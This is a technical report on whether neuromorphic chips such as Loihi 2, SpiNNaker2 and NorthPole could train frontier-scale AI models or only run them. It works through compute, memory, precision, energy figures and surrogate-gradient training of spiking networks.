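# Whether neuromorphic hardware could train frontier-scale AI models or only run them

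## Neuromorphic chips, and the difference between training and inference

A neuromorphic chip is a processor modelled on features of the brain. Most use two of these features: event-driven computation, in which circuits work only when a signal arrives, and memory placed beside the circuits that compute. The engineer Carver Mead proposed one of the first applications in the late 1980s. Their main appeal today is energy efficiency. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) puts the energy needed to fetch 64 bits from a separate memory chip at roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, compared with a few picojoules for an arithmetic operation on the processor. Placing memory beside the computing circuits avoids most of those fetches.

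Almost all large AI models are trained in data centres on GPUs, processors first designed for graphics. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce its error on data. Inference runs the model with the weights fixed. The question is whether neuromorphic chips could train models at the largest scale, which takes about 10^26 arithmetic operations or more, or only run them.

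Governments that want to control AI training need to know which hardware can do it. If neuromorphic chips can train the largest models, a rule that counts only GPUs would miss some training runs. If they can only run models, the rule would still cover the training of new ones, but cheap, low-power chips could let finished models run in many more places, which would make it harder to control deployment and the weights themselves.

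### Spikes and spiking networks

A spike is a brief signal that a model neuron sends only when its internal state crosses a threshold. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. It adds up its inputs in a running total, called the membrane potential, which leaks away a little at every time step. Schegolev, Bastrakova and colleagues (2024), in *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks*, give the update as a single line plus a threshold rule. In the order in which a computer works through it, the calculation is:

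U[t] = λ · V[t−1] + w · X[t]

S[t] = 1 if U[t] > θ, otherwise 0

V[t] = U[t] − S[t] · θ

Here X[t] is the input at step t (1 for a spike, 0 for none), w is the weight on that input, λ is the fraction of the potential that survives from one step to the next, and θ is the threshold. U is the potential before the threshold check, S is the output spike and V is what remains afterwards. Take λ = 0.8, w = 0.6 and θ = 1, and start from zero:

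| Step | Input X | Potential before the check, U | Output spike S | Potential afterwards, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.600 | 0 | 0.600 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.480 | 0 | 0.480 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.384 + 0.600 = 0.984 | 0 | 0.984 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.787 + 0.600 = 1.387 | 1 | 0.387 |

By step 3, two input spikes had added a total of 1.2 to the potential, which would have crossed the threshold of 1 if none of it had leaked away. The leak kept the potential just below 1 and delayed the output by one step, so the output depends on when the inputs arrive as well as how many there are.

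A spiking neural network is one whose units communicate this way. It can represent a quantity by how often a neuron fires (a brighter pixel produces more spikes) or by how early it fires. Between spikes a unit sends nothing, whereas a unit in an ordinary network passes on a number every time the network runs. But the three lines above are plain arithmetic, so a GPU can compute them for millions of neurons, and researchers routinely simulate spiking networks on GPUs.

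### What training adds to inference

Training repeats three operations. The forward pass feeds data through the network to produce an output. The backward pass measures the output's error and calculates how much each weight contributed to it. The weight update then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

A network with a single weight can show all three steps. Suppose the output is y = w · x, with w = 0.5 and x = 2, and the correct answer is 2. The forward pass gives y = 1. With the error defined as ½(y − 2)², the backward pass finds the error's slope with respect to the weight, which is (y − 2) · x = −2. The update subtracts a small multiple of that slope, say a tenth, so w becomes 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7. The next forward pass gives 1.4, which is closer to 2. Inference is the forward pass alone, with w fixed at the value training gave it.

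In a network with many layers, the standard method for the backward pass is backpropagation, which starts at the output and works towards the input. At each layer it takes the error from the layer above, multiplies it by the weights that connect the two layers, and scales the result by the slope of each unit's response. A spike is a jump with no usable slope, so spiking networks need a workaround before backpropagation can train them.

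The two extra operations require capabilities that a machine built for inference can do without. The machine must store values from the forward pass until the backward pass uses them, and it must be able to send error signals in reverse. Its weights must also be writable, at a precision fine enough to record small changes. An 8-bit weight spread over the range from −1 to 1 moves in steps of about 0.008, so an update of 0.001 is lost when the weight is rounded to the nearest step.

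### Three kinds of hardware

The first kind is the digital many-core chip, which spreads a network over many small cores, each with its own memory. Intel's research chip Loihi 2 is the best-known example. According to Intel's 2021 technology brief, *Taking Neuromorphic Computing to the Next Level with Loihi 2*, one chip holds up to a million neurons and 120 million synapses, the weighted connections between neurons. It can store only about 17 million language-model parameters at 8 bits each, because each of its 128 cores has at most 128 kilobytes of synaptic memory. Reaching 120 million synapses requires weights of roughly one bit, or a network that shares or compresses its weights. Abreu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used 8-bit weights when they adapted a language model to the chip in *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2*.

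Loihi 2 can change its own weights. Each synapse follows a programmable rule that combines records of the sending and receiving neurons' activity with a third signal, which can carry an error specific to the receiving neuron. Intel's brief on the chip presents this as support for approximations of backpropagation. It also describes software for training networks elsewhere, using backpropagation itself, before they are loaded onto the chip.

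In April 2024 Intel announced Hala Point, a system of 1,152 Loihi 2 chips in a case the size of a microwave oven. At 8 bits per weight, its cores can hold about 18 billion weights, roughly a tenth of the 175 billion in GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The efficiency figure in the announcement is for inference on an ordinary multilayer network, which was adapted so that its units transmitted only changes in their values and was given random noise as input.

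SpiNNaker2, from the Technical University of Dresden and the University of Manchester, is more general-purpose. Its 152 cores are small ARM processors of the kind used in microcontrollers, and they run both the neurons and the learning rules in software. *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (Scholze, Partzsch and colleagues, 2026) presents this flexibility as the chip's advantage over Loihi 2, whose dedicated circuits fit more neurons into a given area. SpiNNaker2 can also attach up to 4 gigabytes of external memory on each of two interfaces, though its software for spiking networks still uses only the 19.8 megabytes on the chip. The Dresden installation has 35,000 chips and 5 million cores, but software for using it at that scale was still under development in mid-2026, so the core count is a poor guide to what the machine can do now.

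China's Darwin Monkey has more neurons than Hala Point, with over two billion on 960 chips, and draws about 2,000 watts. Patel and Singh cite it as evidence of scale, but neuron counts do not show whether a machine can train anything.

Analog memory arrays are the second kind of hardware, and they work quite differently. The array is a grid of devices whose electrical conductances store the weights. Apply a voltage to each row, and the current through each device equals its conductance times the voltage (Ohm's law). The currents add up along each column, so the column totals are the product of a vector and a matrix:

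I_j = Σ_i G_ij · V_i

A grid of 256 rows and 256 columns performs 65,536 multiplications in one step without moving any weights. Its capacity is the number of devices, or half that if the design uses two devices per weight to represent positive and negative values. Precision depends on how finely the hardware can set each conductance and how much noise disturbs the reading. Power depends heavily on the converters that translate between digital numbers and voltages at the edges of the grid. Electrical pulses can change the weights in place by altering the conductances, but training a network requires these changes to be small and predictable. No single chip represents the whole group, and Patel and Singh describe the devices as early-stage compared with digital accelerators.

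The third kind is the digital inference chip, which copies little from the brain except where it places memory. IBM's NorthPole is the main example. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a chip with 256 cores and 224 megabytes of memory, of which 192 megabytes hold weights and intermediate results. During inference, everything the network needs stays on the chip, and only inputs and outputs move on or off it. The weights are trained offline on other machines, and a host computer loads them at start-up. A full rack of 288 NorthPole cards draws about 30 kilowatts, including the servers.

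| Hardware | Capacity | Precision | Power | Weight changes on the chip | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2, one chip | Up to 1 million neurons and 120 million synapses | 8-bit weights, 24-bit activations | 1.5–2.5 W | Yes, through programmable rules at each synapse | Intel; Abreu and colleagues; Scholze and colleagues |
| Hala Point, 1,152 chips | 1.15 billion neurons, 128 billion synapses | As Loihi 2 | Up to 2,600 W | As Loihi 2 | Intel |
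| SpiNNaker2, one chip | About 150,000 neurons | 8- and 16-bit integers in the accelerators, 32-bit floating point in the processors | 0.24–2.2 W | Yes, in software | Scholze and colleagues |
| Darwin Monkey, 960 chips | Over 2 billion neurons, 100 billion synapses | — | About 2,000 W | — | Patel and Singh |
| Analog memory array | One weight per device or pair of devices | Limited by noise and by how finely conductances can be set | Varies with the converters | Yes, by pulses that alter the conductances | — |
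| NorthPole, one card | 224 MB | 8-, 4- and 2-bit integers, 16-bit floating point | Under 55 W | No, a host computer loads them | DeBole and colleagues |

### Whether NorthPole counts

NorthPole uses no spikes, and people who work on these chips disagree about what to call it. The 2023 paper that introduced it, *Neural inference at the frontier of energy, space, and time*, describes the design as "inspired by the organic brain". Modha (2025), its lead designer, calls it "brain-inspired, silicon-optimized". Neural Loop's guide for enthusiasts calls it neuromorphic in its title, *NorthPole, IBM's Latest Neuromorphic AI Hardware*. Patel and Singh discuss the chip in their neuromorphic chapter but call it near-memory "rather than strictly spiking". Scholze and colleagues compare it with conventional inference chips.

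Defining neuromorphic chips by either spikes or memory placement gives awkward results. If spikes are essential, NorthPole doesn't qualify, and Loihi 2 only partly does, because its messages can carry whole numbers and it also runs ordinary networks. If memory placement is enough, NorthPole qualifies, but so do chips from Groq and Cerebras that also keep weights in on-chip memory and that hardly anyone calls neuromorphic.

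Whether NorthPole counts as neuromorphic matters little for training, which it doesn't do, but a great deal for inference. NorthPole hardware already serves a language model of 8 billion parameters to many users at once. Without it, the field has only much smaller models to show, since Patel and Singh put the largest demonstrated spiking language models two to three orders of magnitude below the models in everyday use. The broad definition is safer for designing controls, because a regulator who left out NorthPole for not spiking would miss the most capable hardware in the group. But under that definition, readers need to check which chip a claim about "neuromorphic" language models is based on.

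### Training a spiking model and training on a neuromorphic chip

These two phrases are easy to confuse. The first describes the model and the second describes the machine, and neither implies the other. The table shows one spiking model on both kinds of machine, then one ordinary model on both.

| | GPU | Neuromorphic chip |
|---|---|---|
| Spiking model | Training: a small classifier, simulated in PyTorch | Training: the same classifier, on one SpiNNaker2 chip |
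| Ordinary model | Training: IBM's Granite 8B, fine-tuned on eight Nvidia H100s | Inference only: the same Granite model, on 84 NorthPole cards |

The top row comes from *Event-based backpropagation on the neuromorphic platform SpiNNaker2* (Béna, Wunderlich and colleagues, 2024), which trains a network of 5 inputs, 120 hidden neurons and 3 outputs to sort points in a yin-yang figure into three classes. The SpiNNaker2 chip performs all three operations. Some cores simulate the neurons forwards in time, then run the calculation in reverse, exchanging error signals. Another core adds up the results and writes new weights back. The backward pass is event-driven, but its error signals are signed floating-point numbers rather than spikes. An off-chip simulation in the software framework PyTorch reached nearly the same accuracy. Although the network is tiny, the result shows that a neuromorphic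 chip can train without outside help.

In the bottom row, DeBole and colleagues took a trained Granite model, reduced its weights to 4 bits and fine-tuned it on the H100s for up to two weeks to recover the lost accuracy before moving it to NorthPole. For readers who don't consider NorthPole neuromorphic, another example of inference that could fill that cell is Abreu and colleagues' work on Loihi 2. They adapted a non-spiking language model of 370 million parameters to the chip, after working out on a GPU how far they could reduce the model's precision. They implemented one block of the model on a single chip and estimated the whole model's speed and energy use from preliminary tests.

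Spiking models are also often trained elsewhere before being loaded onto a neuromorphic chip. Scholze and colleagues used SpiNNaker2 to run a spiking network of 7,859 neurons that recognised hand gestures and had already been trained in PyTorch. The fact that a spiking network runs on a neuromorphic chip therefore doesn't show that it was trained there, even if the chip can train networks.

Training can also be split between a neuromorphic chip and a conventional computer. In what Béna and colleagues call "in-the-loop" training, the chip computes the forward pass, and the computer uses the resulting spikes to perform the backward pass and calculate the new weights. Using the chip during training may even improve the result, because the computer corrects for the way that particular chip behaves. But on-chip learning, in the strict sense, requires the chip itself to compute and store the weight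 changes. In-the-loop training does not qualify, because it depends on the conventional computer to compute them.

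## What a frontier-scale training run requires of a machine

The classifier trained entirely on SpiNNaker2 has about a thousand weights, while the largest language models have a trillion or more. Besides more arithmetic, training at the larger scale requires memory for much more than the weights, enough precision to record very small weight changes, and links fast enough to keep thousands of chips synchronized.

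### The size of the largest runs

Researchers measure a run by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the research institute's guide to calculating these totals, counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. A run is frontier-scale if it takes about 10^26 operations or more, a threshold that some laws also use.

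Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated to be over the threshold. The institute projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. It estimates that the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 operations. According to its *Trends in AI* (2026), the compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

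Estimates of the training compute for the largest models of 2026 are near 10^27 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI Loops 101 (Part 3)*, cites a New York Times figure of nearly 10^27 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, against 1.8 × 10^19 for GPT-1 in 2018. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt also estimated about 10^27 for Anthropic's Mythos, and *Over eight months of progress in two* notes that Epoch AI's trend line gives about the same figure. Nesov (2026), in *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, gives 1.3 × 10^27 for the year's largest model, which he thinks is probably Mythos 5.

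*My picture of the present in AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calculates such a figure by assuming 200,000 of Nvidia's H100 GPUs, which together have a peak of 4 × 10^20 8-bit operations a second. Running at 40% of that peak for three months, they would perform about 1.3 × 10^27 operations. The Mythos estimates all depend on guesses about how much computing power Anthropic had, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

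### Six operations per parameter per token

For language models, a simple rule gives the training compute C from the number of parameters N and the number of tokens D, the word fragments in the training data:

C ≈ 6 · N · D

The factor of six comes from the forward and backward passes. In the forward pass, each weight multiplies one input and the result is added to a total, which takes two operations per token. The backward pass adds four more because it does two calculations of the same size, one to carry the error down to the layer below and one to work out how much each weight should change. The rule leaves out the comparisons a language model makes between tokens, which take up a larger share of the computation as texts get longer.

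Patel and Singh apply the rule to Meta's LLaMA-3 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and get 6.3 × 10^24 operations. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. For these models, N is the number of parameters a single token uses. The base model in Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) has 962 billion parameters but uses 34.7 billion per token. Its main training phase of 30 trillion tokens therefore took about 6.2 × 10^24 operations.

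Marin, an open project that publishes its training as it happens, started a 535-billion-parameter run in September. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) gives 23 billion active parameters and 18 trillion tokens, which works out to 2.5 × 10^24 operations. So a model can have close to a trillion parameters and still fall short of frontier scale, as Microsoft's does by a factor of 16 and Marin's by a factor of 40.

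Microsoft AI trained on 8,192 Nvidia GB200 GPUs, each with a 16-bit peak of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second, and ran them at about 20% of that peak. At this rate the main phase would take around 18 days without interruptions. The same rate per GPU gives a rough check on the GPT-6 Astra estimate. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) quotes OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, saying that this was the company's first run on more than 100,000 GPUs. At that rate, 100,000 GPUs would need about 230 days for 10^27 operations, or under four months at twice the efficiency, so the estimate is at least plausible.

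### Memory

To run a model, a machine needs its weights and some working space. To train one, it also needs the gradients, which record how the error changes with each weight, and the optimizer state, which is what the update rule remembers from earlier steps. The common optimizer Adam keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of its square, and uses them to choose the size of each change. Ordinary mixed-precision training, which calculates in 16 bits and keeps its records in 32, needs 16 bytes per parameter:

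| Stored for each parameter | Bytes |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weight for the calculations | 2 |
| 16-bit gradient | 2 |
| 32-bit master copy of the weight | 4 |
| 32-bit average of the gradient | 4 |
| 32-bit average of the squared gradient | 4 |
| Total | 16 |

Training a trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter requires 16 terabytes of memory, compared with one terabyte to run the same model at 8 bits per parameter. The exact figure depends on the training recipe. Microsoft AI, for example, accumulates gradients in 32 bits, which brings the total closer to 18 bytes per parameter. Unlike compute, this memory depends on all the parameters, including those of experts that a given token doesn't use.

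The machine also has to store activations, the values that each layer produces in the forward pass. It must keep them for every layer and every token until the backward pass uses them. In Microsoft's run, they took up most of the GPUs' memory.

According to its published dimensions, the model has 78 layers and passes a list of 6,656 numbers from each to the next. Saving only these activations, once per layer and in 32 bits, takes about 2 megabytes per token. Microsoft AI's batches contained 134 million tokens, so a whole batch needs about 280 terabytes, many times the memory for the weights, gradients and optimizer state together. To avoid holding all of this in fast memory at once, a machine can work through the batch in smaller pieces, discard activations and recalculate them later, or move them to slower memory. Microsoft AI recalculated some and moved others to the memory of the host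 computers.

### Precision

Even 16-bit weights are too coarse for the smallest updates. In the last phase before reinforcement learning, Microsoft's learning rate was one millionth. Adam scales each gradient by its recent size, so a single update moves a weight by roughly the learning rate. A weight of about 0.01 in BF16, the 16-bit format Microsoft used, can change only in steps of about 0.00006, so rounding would erase an update of one millionth every time. In 32 bits the steps are about a billionth, which is why the optimizer keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights.

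The arithmetic can be much coarser. Microsoft AI used 8-bit numbers for most of the forward pass and for carrying the error backwards, 16-bit numbers for the weight gradients, and 32-bit numbers for running totals. Loihi 2 also has 8-bit weights, which is encouraging for neuromorphic chips, but it works in fixed point, where the steps between values are all the same size. Microsoft's 8-bit numbers are floating-point, with finer steps for smaller values.

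Abreu and colleagues ran into this difference while preparing their language model for inference. One of its formulas contains a constant of one millionth, which becomes zero in the fixed-point format they used, so they raised it to one thousandth. The model lost no accuracy with 16-bit activations, but its average score fell by 10.7% with 8-bit activations. Gradients are harder to fit into a fixed-point format because their sizes vary more and change during training.

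A chip with coarse weights can work around the problem by rounding at random, up or down, with odds that make the result right on average. An 8-bit weight with steps of 0.008 would then change about once in every 8,000 updates of one millionth. Microsoft AI uses random rounding for some gradients, though it still keeps the master weights in 32 bits. A chip can also spread one weight over several memory locations, but it can then hold fewer weights. SpiNNaker2's processors handle 32-bit floating-point numbers directly, so its main limits are memory and speed. Analog memory arrays are also noisy, and their devices wear out when rewritten.

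### Large batches and traffic between chips

A batch is the set of examples that a model processes between one weight update and the next. Averaging the gradients over many examples makes each update less noisy and lets developers divide the work among thousands of chips. Large batches also allow more computation per memory access. A GPU that fetches a weight for one token performs two operations with it before it has to wait for the next weight, but with a thousand tokens ready, it performs two thousand operations per fetch.

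Patel and Singh express this limit as the smaller of two numbers: the chip's peak rate, and its memory bandwidth multiplied by the operations it performs per byte fetched. By Nesov's figures, a GB200 GPU can read about 8 terabytes a second. It must perform about 310 operations per byte to reach its 16-bit peak. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and is used in two operations per token, so about 310 tokens must share each fetch. Token-by-token inference for a single user rarely gets near that many tokens, but training easily exceeds it. In Microsoft's run, each expert handled an average of about 16,000 tokens per step in every rack.

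Dividing the work requires extra communication. Microsoft AI kept a full set of experts in each rack of 64 active GPUs and gave each of the 128 racks different data. Each rack therefore computed different gradients, which had to be combined before the weights could be updated. At 32 bits per value, the gradients come to about 3.8 terabytes per rack. At the rate above, a step takes about seven seconds, so the network has to move the gradients that often.

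Small changes to this arrangement can slow the whole run. When the model grew to a trillion parameters, the team first saved memory by dividing the weights among more GPUs, but collecting the pieces took so long that the backward pass had to wait for the network. Moving activations to the host computers freed enough memory to undo the division. Microsoft, which ran a benchmark on a cluster of the same size, reports that communication overhead and system stability dominate training performance.

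Neuromorphic networks mostly carry short messages between neurons. *SpikeBill* (Oh and Lee, 2026), which presents a simulator of the energy and speed of large spiking networks, describes how chips like Loihi synchronize their cores. After every time step, all cores wait for the slowest core or the busiest link. This works well when there are few messages, but gradient exchange produces several terabytes at once, and a machine would need links fast enough to carry that much data.

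### A trillion parameters on Hala Point

Training a model with a trillion parameters, all active for every token, on about 17 trillion tokens takes 10^26 operations by the 6ND rule.

Each Hala Point has room for about 18 billion 8-bit weights, so holding the model at 8 bits takes about 55 machines, and holding the 16 terabytes needed to train it takes about 890. Using Intel's headline count of 128 billion synapses per machine would reduce these numbers to 8 and 125, but those synapses cannot all hold 8-bit weights.

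Intel gives Hala Point a peak of about 2 × 10^16 8-bit operations a second. Dividing the training compute by that rate gives the following times, with a last column for machines that reach the same 20% of peak as Microsoft's GPUs:

| Training compute | One machine at peak | 1,000 machines at peak | 1,000 machines at 20% of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 16 years | 6 days | 29 days |
| 10^26 | 158 years | 58 days | 290 days |
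| 10^27 | 1,585 years | 1.6 years | 8 years |

Epoch AI estimates that training runs longer than about nine months are a poor choice, because a developer could start later with better chips and methods. A thousand machines running at peak speed would finish a run of 10^26 operations well within that time, but at 20% of peak they would take slightly too long.

A thousand Hala Points would contain 1.15 million Loihi 2 chips, which is a lot for a research chip but not for the AI industry. On paper they would match about 10,000 H100s, based on the H100's 8-bit rate of 1,979 trillion operations a second in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. The largest data centre that Epoch AI knows of has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. So the number of chips alone does not rule out frontier-scale training on neuromorphic hardware. A government or large company could pay for enough of them,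 if someone made them and they could train such models.

Peak figures don't show whether neuromorphic machines could train a frontier-scale model. Intel's figure came from an inference test on a network with 90% of its connections removed and about 10% of its units active. Training would also require the backward pass, the optimizer and 32-bit records, which the test didn't include.

The way Loihi stores weights makes the backward pass awkward. As Oh and Lee explain, each core holds the synapses that end on its own neurons, so the core that receives a spike already has the weights to apply to it. An error signal has to travel through the same weights in the opposite direction, from the receiving neuron to the sender. The machine would need a second copy of the weights, arranged by sender and updated at every step, or some other way to read them in reverse. Microsoft AI's software also prepares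 a reversed copy for the backward pass, but on a GPU this is a routine rearrangement of data in memory.

Activations must also fit in memory. A thousand machines have about 18 terabytes, and the training state takes up 16, leaving about 2 for activations. If the activations needed as much memory as in Microsoft's run, the machines would have to process each batch in well over a hundred pieces. Adding external memory would help, but each access to it would use some of the energy that the chips were designed to save.

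### Operations per watt

Hala Point draws up to 2,600 watts and uses far less energy per operation than current GPUs at the same precision. The GPU figures below use Nesov's estimates of chip speed and the power draw of 72-GPU racks. The GB200's 8-bit rate is half its 4-bit rate.

| Machine | Number format | Peak operations per second | Power | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
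| Hala Point | 8-bit | 2 × 10^16 | 2.6 kW | 7.7 |
| GB200 rack | 8-bit | 3.6 × 10^17 | 140 kW | 2.6 |
| GB200 rack | 4-bit | 7.2 × 10^17 | 140 kW | 5.1 |
| Rubin rack, Nvidia's next generation | 4-bit | 2.5 × 10^18 | 225 kW | 11 |

At 8 bits, Hala Point is three times as energy-efficient as the GB200. Intel's own figure, more than 15 trillion operations per second per watt, would make it about six times as efficient, and implies that the machine drew well under its maximum power during the test. Either lead is useful but modest, and Rubin's 4-bit figure is already higher than Hala Point's 8-bit figure at full power. Hala Point's figure also depends on the sparse network that Intel chose, while the GPU figures assume that every unit is active.

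Sparse activity saves work on an event-driven chip because the chip does nothing for a silent unit. If a tenth of the units are active, it reads only a tenth of the weights for each token. But it has to read weights again for the next token, while a GPU reads every weight once and uses it for the whole batch. With ten tokens in the batch, the GPU also averages a tenth of a read per weight per token, and with more than ten it makes fewer reads than the event-driven chip.

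Many of the GPU's reads go to separate memory chips, though, and by Patel and Singh's figures each of those uses 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as a read on the processor. By this rough calculation, the GPU becomes as energy-efficient as the neuromorphic chip at a batch size between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens, and frontier training uses batches of millions.

The event-driven chip still skips the arithmetic for silent units, which is hard to do on a GPU with a large batch because different tokens leave different units silent. If a random tenth of the units are active for each token, a given unit has only about a 3% chance of staying silent through 32 tokens. But arithmetic uses less energy than reading weights. In Oh and Lee's model of Loihi 2, reading a weight from the chip's own memory takes about 26 times as much energy as the usual estimate for an addition.

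Abreu and colleagues' figures for inference show the same reversal. When their 370-million-parameter model generates one token at a time, Loihi 2 uses an estimated 405 millijoules per token and an H100 about 10,000. When the model reads a text, it can process many tokens together. Loihi 2 then uses 3.7 millijoules per token at any length, while the H100 uses 6.1 at 500 tokens, 2.5 at 4,000 and 0.9 at 16,000. The GPU thus uses about 25 times as much energy as Loihi 2 when generating text, but only about a quarter as much when reading the longest text. This was one small model, and the Loihi 2 figures are preliminary. Still, training a language model resembles reading far more than generating, because all the tokens are available from the start.

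Published energy figures for spiking models often overstate their advantage. Of the 17 papers on spiking transformers and language models that Oh and Lee surveyed, 13 estimated energy by counting operations, and none measured it on a neuromorphic chip. In their simulations, three of the published models would use at least 10 to 26 times the reported energy on Loihi 2, even under favourable assumptions. The simulator matched two published Loihi 2 workloads fairly well, but its estimate for a third was 11 to 22 times too low.

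Some of the missing energy is static power, which a chip draws whether or not any spikes arrive. Static power made up 58 to 88% of the total in the Loihi 2 measurements that Oh and Lee cite. In a training machine with a million chips, every chip would draw it for the whole run.

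## Training spiking networks with surrogate gradients

Training any large model places demands on memory, precision and communication. Training a spiking model also requires a workaround, because spikes have no usable gradient. Researchers substitute a surrogate gradient, and have used this method on GPUs to train spiking language models of up to 2.4 billion parameters from random weights.

### Why a spike blocks backpropagation

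A spiking neuron outputs 0 when its potential is below a threshold and 1 when it is above, so a slight change in potential almost always leaves the output the same. *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* (Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke, 2019) explains that the derivative is therefore zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is undefined. Backpropagation multiplies the error by this derivative at every unit it passes. A single layer of spiking neurons therefore reduces the error signal to zero, and training doesn't change the weights below that layer.

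A surrogate gradient replaces the derivative with a smooth curve, but only in the backward pass. The forward pass still produces spikes of 0 or 1. One common curve has the shape of the arctangent's derivative. Liu (2026), in *SymbolicLight V1*, used this version to train a language model:

g(U − θ) = 1 / (1 + (2 · (U − θ))²)

The surrogate gradient equals 1 when the neuron's potential is at the threshold, 0.5 when it is half a unit away and 0.2 when it is a full unit away. The further the potential is from the threshold, the less of the error the neuron passes back.

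The curve is chosen for convenience, and its theoretical basis is weak. With an ordinary gradient, a small enough step is guaranteed to reduce the error on the current example. *Elucidating the theoretical underpinnings of surrogate gradient learning in spiking neural networks* (2024) found that surrogate gradients are generally not the gradients of any substitute loss, so this guarantee does not apply to them. They have a firmer basis in networks whose neurons fire at random, where the surrogate matches the slope of the firing probability.

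*Stabilizing Direct Training of Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) shows that if the curve is too wide for the spread of potentials, errors flow through neurons that were nowhere near firing, and if it is too narrow, most of the gradient disappears. A poorly chosen curve does more harm in deeper networks. Liu rejected a steep sigmoid curve because its slope peaks at 2.5, which in the worst case would multiply an error by about 60,000 over 12 layers. The arctangent curve's slope never exceeds 1. In a short test, though, both curves reached similar losses after 2,000 steps, so training seems to tolerate a fairly rough substitute gradient.

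### One weight's gradient over three time steps

The neuron from the earlier example has λ = 0.8, w = 0.6 and θ = 1. Its first three inputs were 1, 0 and 1, and its potential reached 0.600, 0.480 and 0.984, so it never fired. If it should have fired at step 3, we can define the error as ½(S[3] − 1)². The slope of the error with respect to the output is S[3] − 1 = −1.

The true derivative makes the gradient zero, so the weight doesn't change, even though the neuron missed its threshold by only 0.016. The surrogate derivative at that distance is 0.999.

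The weight acted at all three steps, so each step can contribute to its gradient. Backpropagation through time "unrolls" the neuron, treating the three steps as three layers that share one weight, and works from the last to the first. Each step back multiplies the error signal by λ, because only that fraction of the potential carried over to the next step. The calculation below leaves the reset out of the backward pass, a common simplification.

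| Step, in backward order | Error signal | Input X | Contribution to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | −1 × 0.999 = −0.999 | 1 | −0.999 |
| 2 | −0.999 × 0.8 = −0.799 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.799 × 0.8 = −0.639 | 1 | −0.639 |
| Total | | | −1.638 |

Subtracting a tenth of the gradient raises w to 0.764. On the next forward pass the potential is 0.764, then 0.611, then 1.253, and the neuron fires at step 3.

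Step 2 contributed nothing because no spike arrived. *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning* (2021) explains that, in general, a surrogate gradient lets errors pass back through a neuron that did not fire, but a connection's weight changes only if a spike arrived through that connection.

### What the time steps cost

The backward pass used the input at every step, and it would also have needed the neuron's potential at every step if the neuron had sent spikes to others during those steps. For a layer of N neurons over T steps, the machine must store about N × T values, whereas an ordinary layer that processes the same input once stores N.

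Actual memory use can be even higher. In *Scaling Spike-driven Transformer with Efficient Spike Firing Approximation Training*, Yao, Qiu and colleagues (2024) report that training one spiking image classifier with ten time steps takes about 20 times as much memory as training its ordinary counterpart. In Microsoft's trillion-parameter run, saving one activation per layer and token took about 280 terabytes per batch. Four time steps per token would raise that to over 1,100 terabytes.

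Training is also slower, because a neuron must finish each time step before it starts the next, and GPUs are fast only when they can do many calculations at once.

The machine can avoid storing the history by carrying the derivatives forward in time along with the potentials. But the exact version of this method needs on the order of N³ values for a layer of N neurons, or about a billion for a thousand neurons. Approximations need far fewer, and some of the local learning rules in the next section were developed from them.

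### Vision models that train on whole numbers

The best directly trained vision models avoid time steps during training. In Yao and colleagues' method, each neuron outputs a whole number, say from 0 to 4, in a single step. At inference, the number becomes a run of spikes, so a 3 becomes three spikes followed by silence. Training on eight Nvidia A100 GPUs was about nine times faster than with ordinary time steps.

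Their largest model, with 173 million parameters, reached 86.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a test of sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. Spikformer, an early spiking Transformer, had reached 74.81%, according to *Adaptive Spiking Neurons for Vision and Language Modeling* (2026). The newer result is close to those of ordinary vision models, though one of these, CAFormer, gets 85.2% with a third of the parameters. *SAFformer* (2026) used the same training method and scored 80.44% with 27 million parameters.

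These scores may not hold when the model runs on spikes instead of numbers. The proof that a number and its run of spikes are equivalent covers only linear operations, but a Transformer's attention multiplies activations by each other. If two neurons each output 2, the product is 4, but if each spikes once in each of two time steps, their spikes coincide only twice, which gives 2. Xue, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Time-Aligned Spiking Self-Attention*, tested a small model of this design and saw its accuracy drop from 75.41% to 47.62% when it ran on spikes. Multiplying only values from the same time step during training raised the spiking accuracy to 74.53%. Their model had 5 million parameters, so it is unclear how much of the 86.2% the largest model would keep.

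The fix keeps most of the reduction in memory and training time. On a smaller image task with four time steps, Xue and colleagues measured 4.2 gibibytes of memory use for conventional spiking training and 0.7 for their method, which also ran nearly three times as fast.

During training, then, these models are close to ordinary low-precision networks, which is why they train quickly on GPUs. The method removes most of the spiking from training, and a neuromorphic chip would need that spiking to have an advantage at this stage.

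### Exact gradients at spike times

A spike's timing can change smoothly even though its size cannot, so the slope of the spike time can be calculated without a substitute curve. Suppose a neuron has no leak and its potential rises by w every millisecond. It reaches a threshold of 1 after 1/w milliseconds, so with w = 0.5 it fires at 2 milliseconds. The slope of 1/w is −1/w², or −4 at w = 0.5, which correctly predicts that raising w to 0.51 makes the neuron fire about 0.04 milliseconds earlier.

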